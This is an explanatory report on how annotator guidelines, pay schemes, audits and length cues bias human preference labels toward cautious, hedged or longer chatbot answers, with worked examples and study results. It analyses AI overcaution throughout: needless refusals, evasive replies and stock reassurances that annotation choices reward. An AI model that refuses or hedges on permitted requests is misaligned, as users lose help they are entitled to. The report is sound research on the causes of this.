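| How annotators settle the 80 ties | Evasive model wins | Its lead in Bradley-Terry score |
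|---|---|---|
| At random | 55 | +0.20 |
| In favour of the less evasive reply | 15 | −1.73 |

Annotators in both rows agree about which replies are harmful, so the whole change in score comes from one sentence in their instructions.

In one of its tests of InstructGPT, OpenAI used a tie-breaking rule that favoured caution. Annotators saw the start of a sentence, which was sometimes rude or violent, and ranked several continuations. OpenAI told them to prioritise differences in toxicity if all the continuations were plausible, so a slightly less toxic continuation would beat a slightly more plausible one.

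Even so, the annotators ranked the least toxic model last. Its continuations also made the least sense, and the rule applied only when every continuation was plausible. That condition presumably stopped the annotators from rewarding text merely for being inoffensive.

### The American hotline

Annotators can also favour the wrong kind of caution when their instructions leave something out. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked replies to requests about self-harm. Some preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

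The caution here is a referral to outside help, not a hedge or a needless refusal, and some kind of referral is often the right response to such a request. These annotators erred by rewarding a phone number that not everyone could use. Mu and colleagues argue that instructions that are too vague force annotators to rely on their own biases, and the resulting model may be too cautious or judgmental.

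The example makes that argument plausible but is weak evidence for it. The researchers don't report how many annotators favoured the hotline, or compare them with a group whose instructions covered users abroad. The annotators might have overlooked a more detailed rule as well.

OpenAI gave annotators much more detailed guidance for the safety labels it used as a baseline in the same paper. For a request that the model should refuse, a perfect refusal earned 7 out of 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and any reply containing forbidden content got 1. The annotators knew the company's policies and had been labelling similar prompts for months. Even so, the first set of labels had too few examples of the model refusing safe requests, which annotators were meant to mark down. OpenAI had asked for "diverse" replies without specifying how many of these refusals to include. The researchers write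 that collecting good human data can require weekly audits to look for such gaps.

Google DeepMind tried to avoid vagueness by asking annotators about one rule at a time. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 rules. One rule barred it from offering financial advice but allowed it to answer general questions about investment. Annotators received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, they picked the best of several replies without having to apply a particular rule.

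Under this arrangement, an annotator can record that a direct answer was the best reply and leave rule-breaking to the other task. The exception for general investment questions also protects useful answers that a simple ban would discourage. But a specific rule can still be strict. If a developer banned all medical advice, Answer A about ibuprofen would clearly break the rule, while B might be allowed because it sends the user to a doctor. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their requirements were still ambiguous and that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

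### Tests that change the guidelines

Cleaner experiments exist for other labelling tasks. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) gave language models acting as annotators either a minimal description of the task and labels or the full guidelines written for human annotators. Every model tested performed substantially better on every dataset with the full guidelines.

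The change in guidelines is the obvious explanation for this result, while none of the three industry cases points as clearly to a cause. But the annotators were models, and the tasks had reference labels. The result shows that detailed guidelines can bring labels closer to what the people who write them want, but it doesn't show how strongly a sentence about humility would affect a person's choice between two chatbot replies.

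Anthropic observed the same effect less formally when it replaced human harmlessness labels with the judgements of a model that compared replies according to written principles. A system trained on those judgements could become too harsh or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. They thought this improved the replies but did not report a measurement.

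Evidence on people comes from work on datasets that test language understanding. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases often attributed to crowdworkers begin in the dataset creators' instructions. Other researchers had tried to reduce repetitive patterns by giving crowdworkers as little guidance as possible, to encourage imagination.

In several well-known datasets, crowdworkers write the questions and can easily imitate examples in the instructions. Annotators who choose between two finished answers have less room to imitate, but they could still use the examples as a template for the better answer. For example, Anthropic's guidance praised a reply about introducing a dog to a cat. The reply ended by recommending a vet or trainer if serious problems arose. An annotator could conclude that good advice ends with a referral, even when the question doesn't need one.

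### Guidelines from 2025 and 2026

Guidelines recently published by academic teams vary considerably in how much they tell annotators what to value. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive or marked the two "about the same". The researchers wanted to learn whether people liked personalised replies, so they avoided suggesting that more personalisation was better. A study of caution could likewise ask which answer people would want and leave words like "humble" and "safe" out of the instructions.

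Ten of the participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. A test of instructions, like a test of formats, would therefore need a baseline from repeated comparisons.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* gave annotators much more direction. Sixteen annotators compared long research reports on four dimensions and had to choose a winner. Before starting, each judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 16. The researchers described this as a way to align how people understood the four dimensions, not to impose one taste, but the two are hard to separate in practice. If the researchers had preferred heavily qualified reports in the practice pairs, an annotator who liked plain ones would have had to judge as they did or leave the study.

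*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined whether people favour features such as length, jargon and neat structure. Its instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses" and to justify their judgements in detail. People who have just read this may give formatting more weight than they otherwise would, so the results could overstate how much people care about structure.

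These guidelines come from research teams, and large developers may use very different ones. Under OpenAI's detailed evaluation instructions for InstructGPT, a much more helpful answer could beat one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas.

The table applies several of the instructions to the two ibuprofen answers. The winners are predictions from the wording, not experimental results.

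| What the annotator reads | Where | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more helpful and honest reply | Bai and colleagues, basic helpfulness task | A, the direct answer |
| Expect extra humility on important questions, and encouragement to seek expert advice | Bai and colleagues, expanded guidance | B, the cautious answer |
| Choose the more harmful reply, which then counts as the loser | Bai and colleagues, red teaming | B |
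| Put helpfulness first | Ouyang and colleagues, training labels | A |
| Put truthfulness and harmlessness first, especially in medicine | Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | B |
| Choose the answer you would prefer to receive | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | A, for most people |

### Is an instruction to be cautious a bias?

A developer could object that the table shows nothing wrong. If a company wants its model to send people with medical questions to a doctor, it has to tell annotators that. Annotators who then choose B are applying the company's policy, and calling the result a bias makes it sound like a mistake.

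Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to assess this objection by asking what annotators are for. Coyne describes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
- **Evidence.** Annotators supply independent information, either about facts or about what a community believes.
- **Authority.** Annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the model behaves.

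The objection is strongest if the annotators' job is to judge as the designers would. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers openly said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. In such cases, designers who include a line about humility are telling annotators what they want, and an annotator who ignores it is making a mistake.

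Telling annotators that good answers are humble is a problem if they are supposed to provide evidence, because it makes their choices less independent. Coyne thinks Anthropic's early work used annotators this way, since the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne makes a similar criticism of the Slack channel where Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators, but accepts that it may have been necessary in practice. If annotators are meant to represent the public, a company that tells them how cautious to be makes part of the decision for them.

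Even if annotators extend the designers' judgement, the policy defence covers only the labels that the designers would endorse. In all three cases, the designers rejected the behaviour that their labels had encouraged, so these are failures of extension rather than policies. OpenAI listed the pumpkin answer among the model's "simple mistakes". Anthropic decided that evasiveness was a problem and told crowdworkers to vote against it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to give an American phone number to users in other countries.

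A developer can check for such failures with fairly little effort by having the people who wrote the instructions judge a sample of pairs without seeing the annotators' choices. If the writers prefer the direct answer on pairs where most annotators chose the hedge, the instructions have led annotators to favor hedging more than the writers intended. If both groups choose the hedge, the labels accurately reflect the developer's policy of hedging, though users may dislike it.

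Part of the difficulty is that "which answer is better?" combines several questions. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on different qualities and choosing the annotators' role for each. Annotators should give evidence on factual matters, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, while tone can mostly follow the designers' wishes. For the ibuprofen pair, a company may reasonably decide how much warning to attach, but not whether most healthy adults can safely take both drugs. If an instruction about humility leads annotators to mark a correct "yes" as less truthful, the tone policy has distorted the factual evidence.

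Coyne also warns against misattribution, in which a developer describes annotators as independent while keeping much of the control. A company that tells annotators to prefer cautious answers can defend the result as its own choice, but it can't cite the same labels as proof that people prefer caution.

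## What do pay and quality checks reward?

Pay and quality checks mostly reward annotators for choosing the answer that a checker or another annotator would choose. If annotators expect those people to prefer caution, they have a reason to pick the cautious answer regardless of their own opinion of it. But nobody seems to have varied annotators' pay or audits and counted how often refusals or hedged answers won. The experiments on incentives asked people to count cameras, report which sweet they had received or choose between beers, so applying their results to cautious answers is an inference.

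### Who gets the work

OpenAI tested applicants before letting them label data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants flagged text that could stir strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks too and looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, looking for an average of 6. Applicants also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

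The researchers wanted annotators with "a high propensity to detect and respond to sensitive content". Someone who quickly notices danger may also like answers with warnings, so testing for this could have selected cautious annotators. However, applicants would have lost marks for disagreeing with the researchers whether they flagged harmless text or missed a slur. The ranking test rewarded applicants who shared the researchers' taste, which may have been for plain answers.

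OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. These annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the tested group's 73%, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The test doesn't seem to have selected people with unusual tastes overall, but the two groups could still differ on sensitive prompts, because these figures are averages over all prompts.

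Anthropic selected annotators for their writing. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and kept working with those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and they found writing easier to spot-check than labels. They measured agreement only afterwards and did not use it to filter annotators. Keeping the conversation interesting therefore helped an annotator stay on the project, while guessing which reply the researchers would prefer gained them little.

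Whether the low agreement that Anthropic found, about 63%, is a drawback of this choice depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that testing annotators against the designers' labels makes sense if their job is to extend the designers' judgement. If they are supposed to represent a population whose members disagree, high agreement should not be expected, and removing dissenters removes the information the developer was paying for. The choice of annotators can matter a good deal. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cite work in which changing the make-up of a panel altered 14% of its verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

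Anthropic's annotators may still have felt some pressure to please, because their records on Mechanical Turk carry over from one employer to the next. Employers there can reject work, and a worker with too many rejections can lose access to the site. Many employers also hire only workers with high approval rates.

### Pay and checks in 2025 and 2026

Piece rates reward speed. If a company pays 50 cents per comparison, an annotator who spends three minutes on each one earns $10 an hour, and one who skims in a minute earns $30. Hourly pay removes that incentive unless the company also limits the time for each task.

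Some companies seem to pay by the hour and also limit the time for each task. GlobalLogic, a contractor, employs people to rate the output of Google's AI. Outlook Business, summarising an investigation by WIRED, reports pay of $28 to $32 an hour for GlobalLogic's own "super raters" and $18 to $22 for people it later hired through other firms. Particle News, summarising the same investigation, reports that workers described strict timers of about five minutes per task. At $20 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.67. An annotator who takes nine minutes to check a claim about a drug interaction won't lose pay immediately, but will fall behind schedule.

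A time limit could favour caution, because annotators can recognise a refusal in seconds but need much longer to check a direct answer. Without time to check, they might choose the refusal to be safe. They might equally choose the direct answer because it sounds confident, as crowdworkers did when they missed errors in assertive text. No one has measured either effect for cautious answers.

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 rates on 49 platforms. These listings include jobs for programmers and other specialists, so they are a poor guide to what people earn for comparing chatbot answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced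 degrees.

Even well-paid work can be insecure. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a writer it calls Katya, who took work from the data company Mercor and had to install monitoring software. She spent hours on each task, writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and other workers reviewed her work. The company paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. Her next offer was to assess real chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

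*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, unpaid training and loss of access to work among the workers' complaints. People in this position have good reason to avoid labels that a supervisor might question. Munir and colleagues use the term "performative alignment" to describe one result, in which the threat of non-payment leads workers, particularly in the Global South, to suppress their own view and guess what the employer wants. The evidence the researchers review comes from many kinds of labelling, and they don't report that the guess is usually the cautious answer.

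### Checking labels against known answers

A company can check an annotator's work by mixing in test items that its own staff have already labelled and measuring how often the labels match. This works well for a question like "Is there a dog in this picture?" but is less reliable for comparing answers, where thoughtful people often disagree.

Suppose a company tests annotators on 20 pairs and requires them to match the staff's choice on at least 15, the same 75% that OpenAI used as a loose cutoff. An honest annotator who agrees with the staff 73% of the time, about the rate at which OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another, would fail 46% of the time. That gives the annotator a strong reason to learn what the staff like.

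Auditors can also review ordinary labels. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes an unusually thorough system for a dataset about harmful answers. Seventy full-time crowdworkers labelled the pairs, a quality team reviewed every labelled pair against the researchers' standards, and the researchers then checked each batch themselves. They disagreed with the crowdworkers most about sensitive topics such as gun control, and about whether an answer has to be correct to count as harmless.

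The researchers blamed their own criteria, which sorted answers too simply into harmful and harmless. After they changed their approach, agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%. They took this as a sign that they and the crowdworkers now understood the task the same way. The rise could also mean that the crowdworkers had learned what the checkers would accept, and agreement figures alone can't show which is right. A clearer standard is still an improvement if the crowdworkers' job is to apply the researchers' definition of harm.

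### An audit with unequal penalties

Audits can make cautious labels rational even for an annotator who prefers direct answers. Suppose an annotator is comparing a direct answer with a refusal and isn't sure the direct answer is safe. Under a hypothetical audit, they lose 5 points for choosing an answer later found to be harmful and 1 point for choosing a refusal later found to be needless.

If p is the annotator's confidence that the direct answer is safe, choosing that answer loses 5 × (1 − p) points on average, and choosing the refusal loses p points. The direct answer loses fewer points only when 5 × (1 − p) is less than p, so p must be above 5/6, or about 83%.

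| Confidence that the direct answer is safe | Average cost of choosing it | Average cost of choosing the refusal | Cheaper choice | Cheaper choice if both mistakes cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.00 | 0.40 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 | Refusal | Direct answer |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | Direct answer | Direct answer |

If the two penalties are equal, the annotator should choose whichever answer is more likely to be right, so the threshold is one half. In general, the threshold is the penalty for approving harm divided by the sum of the two penalties.

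Suppose the annotator is 75% confident that the direct answer is safe in each of 100 pairs, and that this confidence is accurate, so the direct answer is safe in 75 of them. Always choosing the refusal adds 75 penalty points, compared with 125 for always choosing the direct answer. An annotator who minimises the penalty therefore mislabels 75 of the 100 pairs, and the reward model is trained on data in which the refusal wins all 100.

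The developer asked the annotator which answer was better. The annotator thinks the direct one probably is, but the penalties lead them to choose the cautious one, so the label records neither their opinion nor their doubt. A developer might defend the penalties by saying that a harmful answer is five times as bad as a needless refusal. That could be a good reason for a chatbot to refuse when it is unsure, but the developer still wouldn't know which answer the annotator thought was better.

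Penalties can be unequal in practice even if the rules make them equal. Suppose both mistakes carry a 1-point penalty, but auditors catch half of the harmful approvals and only a tenth of the needless refusals. The average penalties are then 0.5 and 0.1, and the threshold is 5/6 again. Harmful approvals may well be easier to catch, because dangerous instructions stand out, while an auditor who sees a refusal has to work out whether an answer would have been safe. Auditing fewer labels wouldn't change the threshold, since it would reduce both average penalties by the same proportion. But annotators would have less reason to care about the audit, and more of them might report what they think.

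Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as tied, and left ties out of the reward model's training. If a tie costs 0.5 points in the invented audit, annotators should call one whenever they are between 50% and 90% confident that the direct answer is better. Pairs at 75% confidence, which would have counted as wins for the refusal, then drop out of the training data. So do pairs between 83% and 90%, which would have counted as wins for the direct answer.

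An audit can also discourage caution. If an annotator loses 5 points for preferring a needless refusal and 1 point for approving a harmful answer, choosing the direct answer loses fewer points on average whenever the annotator is more than one-sixth confident that it is safe. In later safety guidance, OpenAI told annotators to mark down refusals of safe requests, so an auditor who enforced it would penalise over-refusal too. We can calculate which answer a given set of penalties favours, but to apply this to a real project we would need to know what annotators think they will lose for each mistake.

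### Paying annotators to agree

Companies can avoid the cost of auditors by comparing annotators with one another and paying a bonus when their labels match. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) explain in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that this scheme pays the most for the most common answer, because that answer is the most likely to match. In the ESP game, two players earned points for giving an image the same label, which encouraged them to type very common words. The game countered this by making such words "taboo" and giving no points for them.

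Suppose, for example, that 70% of annotators usually choose the cautious answer to questions like the ibuprofen one. One annotator prefers the direct answer. Having seen its merits, they raise their estimate of how likely a colleague is to choose it too, from 30% to 40%. If the company pays 10 cents for matching a colleague's choice, the direct answer earns 4 cents on average and the cautious one earns 6, so the annotator earns more by misreporting their preference.

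Faltings and colleagues propose a remedy called the Peer Truth Serum. It still pays only for a match, but divides the payment by how common the answer usually is. With a base payment of 5 cents, a match on the direct answer pays 5/0.3, or 16.7 cents, and a match on the cautious answer pays 5/0.7, or 7.1 cents.

| What the annotator reports | Average pay at 10 cents a match | Average pay when rarer answers pay more |
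|---|---|---|
| The direct answer, which they prefer | 4.0 cents | 6.7 cents |
| The cautious answer | 6.0 cents | 4.3 cents |

The remedy rewards honesty as long as preferring an answer raises an annotator's estimate for it by a larger proportion than for any other answer. Here the estimate for the direct answer rose by a third, while the estimate for the cautious one fell.

A simple bonus for agreeing with colleagues favours caution only if annotators expect those colleagues to choose the cautious answer. If 70% of colleagues usually chose the direct answer, the same bonus would discourage annotators from voting for the cautious answer when they preferred it. Arena users rejected ethical refusals so heavily that annotators with similar colleagues would earn more by voting against refusals, even justified ones. The bonus is more likely to favour caution on medical questions with instructions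 to be humble.

### Do people really report the expected answer?

Faltings and colleagues review several experiments in which paying workers for agreeing with each other made them more accurate. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested a wide range of incentives on workers who classified the content of a website, and found that schemes based on agreement worked best. They thought workers became more objective when they considered how others were likely to respond. Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words, and found that paying them for matching a random colleague improved accuracy more than paying them for matching a known answer. In these tasks, however, no answer was much more likely than the rest beforehand, so workers had no obvious guess.

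Faltings and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34, but to create such a guess, they told some workers that images like this contained 60 devices on average. Each version of the task ran in two batches of 50. The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

| Payment | Error without a hint | Error with the false hint |
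|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| 1 cent, plus 1 for a match near the expected count or 6 for a match elsewhere | Not tested | 0.80 |

Under agreement pay, the false hint increased the error nearly tenfold, but the error was still lower than with no bonus. The results therefore don't show that agreement pay made people follow the hint more closely. They suggest that agreement pay left much of a shared bias in place, while paying more for unexpected answers removed most of it.

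That reading is uncertain, because only the fourth scheme differed from no bonus by more than chance could easily explain. When the researchers offered a flat 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the false hint fell to 2.84, slightly lower than with agreement pay. Different versions also ran at different times, so the workers may have differed. When the hint was correct, promising a bonus for a "reasonable" count raised the error from 2.94 to 9.10. Unclear quality standards may be worse than no bonus, but one photograph is not enough evidence to conclude this.

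The Peer Truth Serum is a peer prediction method. These methods pay people by comparing their reports, with payments set so that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction payments, with more than 3,000 recruits (*Trick or Treat*).

In their game, participants played children who had each secretly received a sweet from the same house. One kind of house gave out mostly one sweet, and another gave out a different mix. A clown asked all the players what they had received and paid each one according to the whole group's claims. Players could claim either sweet. Most versions repeated the game for 20 rounds. Under one payment rule, honest players would average 91 cents a round. If they all claimed the same sweet whatever they had received, each would earn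 $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the sweet.

Under peer prediction, most players learned to make the same claim as the others when doing so paid more than honesty. When the researchers changed the rules to make identical claims unprofitable or unstable, players stopped making them but still weren't honest. Most players told the truth consistently when peer prediction wasn't used.

Annotators could coordinate in a similar way by always choosing the refusal. But the payments don't favour caution in particular, so annotators could also coordinate by always choosing the answer on the left, or by following any other rule that everyone is likely to think of.

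The game also made coordination easier than most annotation would. Players stayed with the same group and saw a summary of its earlier claims, and the instructions presented a false claim as acceptable. Faltings and colleagues object that, unlike ordinary crowd work, the game was repeated and took little effort. An annotator working alone may not know what colleagues are choosing, unless audit reports or a shared chat room reveal it.

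Researchers are still developing alternatives, such as a method that Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) propose for yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can verify. People decide whether to make the effort to form an opinion, then bet on whether "yes" answers will be more or less common than expected. An annotator could similarly bet that a cautious answer will win more votes than such answers usually do. Because the bet already accounts for the usual number of votes, repeating the expected answer earns nothing. In one of their experiments, the method motivated people to make the effort to acquire information, but they did not test it on chatbot answers.

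### Expecting to justify a choice

Some annotators must also explain their labels to a reviewer. Simonson tested whether expecting to justify a choice strengthens the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it falls between the others. In a pilot with 147 students, one group heard that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to defend those choices. Others were promised confidentiality. The compromise effect was significantly stronger in the group that expected to be evaluated.

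A larger study with 372 students did not confirm this. Being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points on average, but expecting to justify the choice added only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The warning that students might have to justify their choices may have been too weak. Those who received it rated the chance of this happening at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.2 for the others. At Simonson's own university, where the warning was more convincing, it strengthened the effect.

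Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to particular choices. They thought a compromise was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify, and some called people who habitually choose the middle "wishy washy". An annotator who fears complaints might therefore pick a hedged answer, while one who has to write a reason might find "it gives the correct dose" easier to write than a defence of vagueness. This is speculation, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat audits and written explanations as the same kind of check.

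Pairwise comparisons have no middle option, but Simonson's study included some choices between two products. When students chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one, 64% of those who expected their choice to stay confidential picked the better beer, against 73% of those who expected it to be evaluated. Each group had only about 62 students, so this difference could easily be chance. In a version with a third beer, the gap was 20 points. Simonson suggests that students thought their classmates would approve of the better beer.

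Annotators usually know more about the people who will judge them than these students did, because they have guidelines and feedback. Simonson argued, about a related effect, that knowing an evaluator's preferences would probably influence choices more than how the options were arranged. If that holds for annotators, expecting a review should make them lean toward whatever they believe the reviewer likes, which may be a refusal on one project and a plain answer on another.

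Developers could use records they already have to test whether audits make labels more cautious. Where auditors pick labels at random, chance determines which of the annotators who approved a harmful answer are told about the mistake. If those who were told choose more refusals over their next few hundred comparisons than those who weren't, the audits are having that effect. The same comparison among annotators who approved a needless refusal would show whether audits can also make labels less cautious.

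## Why do longer answers tend to win?

Longer answers win partly because they contain more of what people want, and partly because people treat length as a sign of quality. In the most informative experiment, lawyers chose the better of two documents 70% of the time when it was longer, but only 44% of the time after researchers lengthened the worse one. A preference for length can therefore favor answers with added warnings, which make them longer, and disfavor bare refusals, which are very short.

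### Usefulness, effort and visibility

A longer answer may simply be more useful. If repotting a plant takes five steps, an answer that gives only three is worse. Annotators who don't have time to check an answer may also take its length as a sign of effort or completeness. Showing two answers side by side may add to this effect by making length easier to notice.

Length bias means preferring the longer answer beyond what its content earns, so a preference for useful detail doesn't count. Each explanation makes a different prediction about padding, which is extra wording that adds no information:

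| Why longer answers win | What padding should do |
|---|---|
| They contain more of use | Nothing, or some harm |
| Length is a cue for effort or completeness | Help, especially with annotators who read little |
| Length stands out when answers are side by side | Help more in comparisons than in single ratings |

Padding an answer doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that rewriting an answer in more words can also change its fluency and style. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) combined annotators' choices with estimates of how long they looked at each word. Data like this could show whether annotators who chose a long answer had read it.

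### How often people choose the longer answer

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, found almost no preference for longer answers. Each of 75 experienced Mechanical Turk workers compared 30 pairs of answers to a single question. They had to choose one answer from each pair, and chose the longer one 52% of the time.

That figure doesn't rule out length bias. The answers came from models of very uneven quality, so a preference for length could have cancelled out a dislike of rambling. The workers also saw a reference answer, so they had something better than length to judge by.

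Users of Scale AI's chat application, who could choose either answer or call both good or both bad, showed a much stronger preference for longer answers. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Such large differences in length are unusual in ordinary annotation, and the longer answer may often have been more thorough.

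The preference also varies by language and by how much longer the answer is. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, people slightly preferred longer answers, and this preference grew with the gap in length until the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that some of the longest answers contained gibberish. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people who judged the relevance of answers in Hindi preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time.

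A Scale AI finding suggests that people judge answers partly by how much effort seems to have gone into them. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even when the analysis accounted for length and formatting. The researchers suggest that users subconsciously took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledge that the slower answers may have been better in ways the analysis missed.

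### Reversing which document is longer

*JudgmentBench* deliberately varied length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers judged them. The better document was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 67% of the time.

Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. In each pair, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800.

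The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate how much of its original advantage came from length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped it as much as being shorter now hurt it. Write L for the effect of length and Q for everything else, both in percentage points:

Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, which leaves 7.0 for Q. About two-thirds of the original 20-point advantage was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is rough, and the share due to everything else could be from 6% to 57%.

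Not all of the two-thirds figure can be called bias because, as the researchers point out, a model that writes 1,800 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer document when the gap in length was large. They chose the better document 64% of the time for the smallest quarter of gaps and 66% for the largest. If they had wanted the extra content, a bigger gap should presumably have mattered more, so this looks more like a response to length as a cue.

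On other tasks in the same project, the lawyers scored documents one at a time against a rubric, and the better document, which was usually longer, scored higher only 54% of the time. We would expect this if length is less noticeable without a second document beside it. However, the rubric also directed attention to particular points, and lawyers spent a median of 4.7 minutes on each rubric score and 1.9 minutes on each comparison. The researchers suggest that comparisons may be faster partly because people rely on shortcuts such as length.

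### Crowdworkers and experts

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used GPT-4 to write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Half were about 100 words long and half about 50, and some contained deliberate errors. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The researchers had 377 crowdworkers compare the answers side by side, with the option of a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji reported Elo ratings, which imply these chances of winning:

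| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Long answer with major errors beats short correct answer | 58% | 31% |

Experts and crowdworkers preferred the longer correct answer about equally, perhaps because 100 words leave room for more useful advice. They differed when the longer answer was badly wrong, which suggests that the experts checked more carefully, though the experts' ratings rest on few comparisons. The crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while most people need closer to 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers. Wu and Aji note that the judging criteria included level of detail, so some of the preference for length may have come from the instructions.

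Experts can also favour longer answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians and found that the winning answers were systematically longer. Yet clinicians gave failing scores for accuracy to 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. The tasks may explain some of this gap, because models did especially badly at interpreting heart traces, and their answers on that task may have been longer.

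Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three "surface" features, but completeness is surely part of what makes a clinical answer good, so the result doesn't show that the clinicians valued appearance over substance.

### Do people want the extra words?

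In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Length had more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature studied. It had less weight for people who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect a real preference about length.

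People also prefer information to padding when descriptions are the same length. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) showed 30 participants images with pairs of descriptions. In the main comparison, the two descriptions were equally long, but one added details and the other restated a short caption in more words. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the informative version mentioned the Nintendo Wii, and the padded one said they were "engaged in the activity of playing a video game".

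Participants clearly preferred the informative descriptions. The researchers knew that annotators often use length as a shortcut, so the instructions warned that a long description might contain less information than a short one. Without the warning, participants might have paid less attention to content. The descriptions being compared were also the same length, so the result doesn't show whether people would choose a padded text over a shorter one.

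*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found a similar difference between detail and length. Students showed more understanding after responses with concrete elaboration, but when the analysis controlled for elaboration, they showed less understanding after longer responses. The researchers did not vary the length themselves, so tutors may have written more for students who were already struggling.

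*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) classified the content of chatbot answers and found that about 18% was irrelevant information and 5% conversational filler. The rest was mainly the answer itself and additional information, so penalising length would penalise these too.

### Models as judges

LLM judges often favour length more than people do, but not always. In the study by Koo and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 56% of the time and ChatGPT 63%. Across all 16 models, the figure ranged from 38% to 66%. ChatGPT's figure rose to 69% when the researchers asked which answer was more accurate, factual and helpful as well as more coherent.

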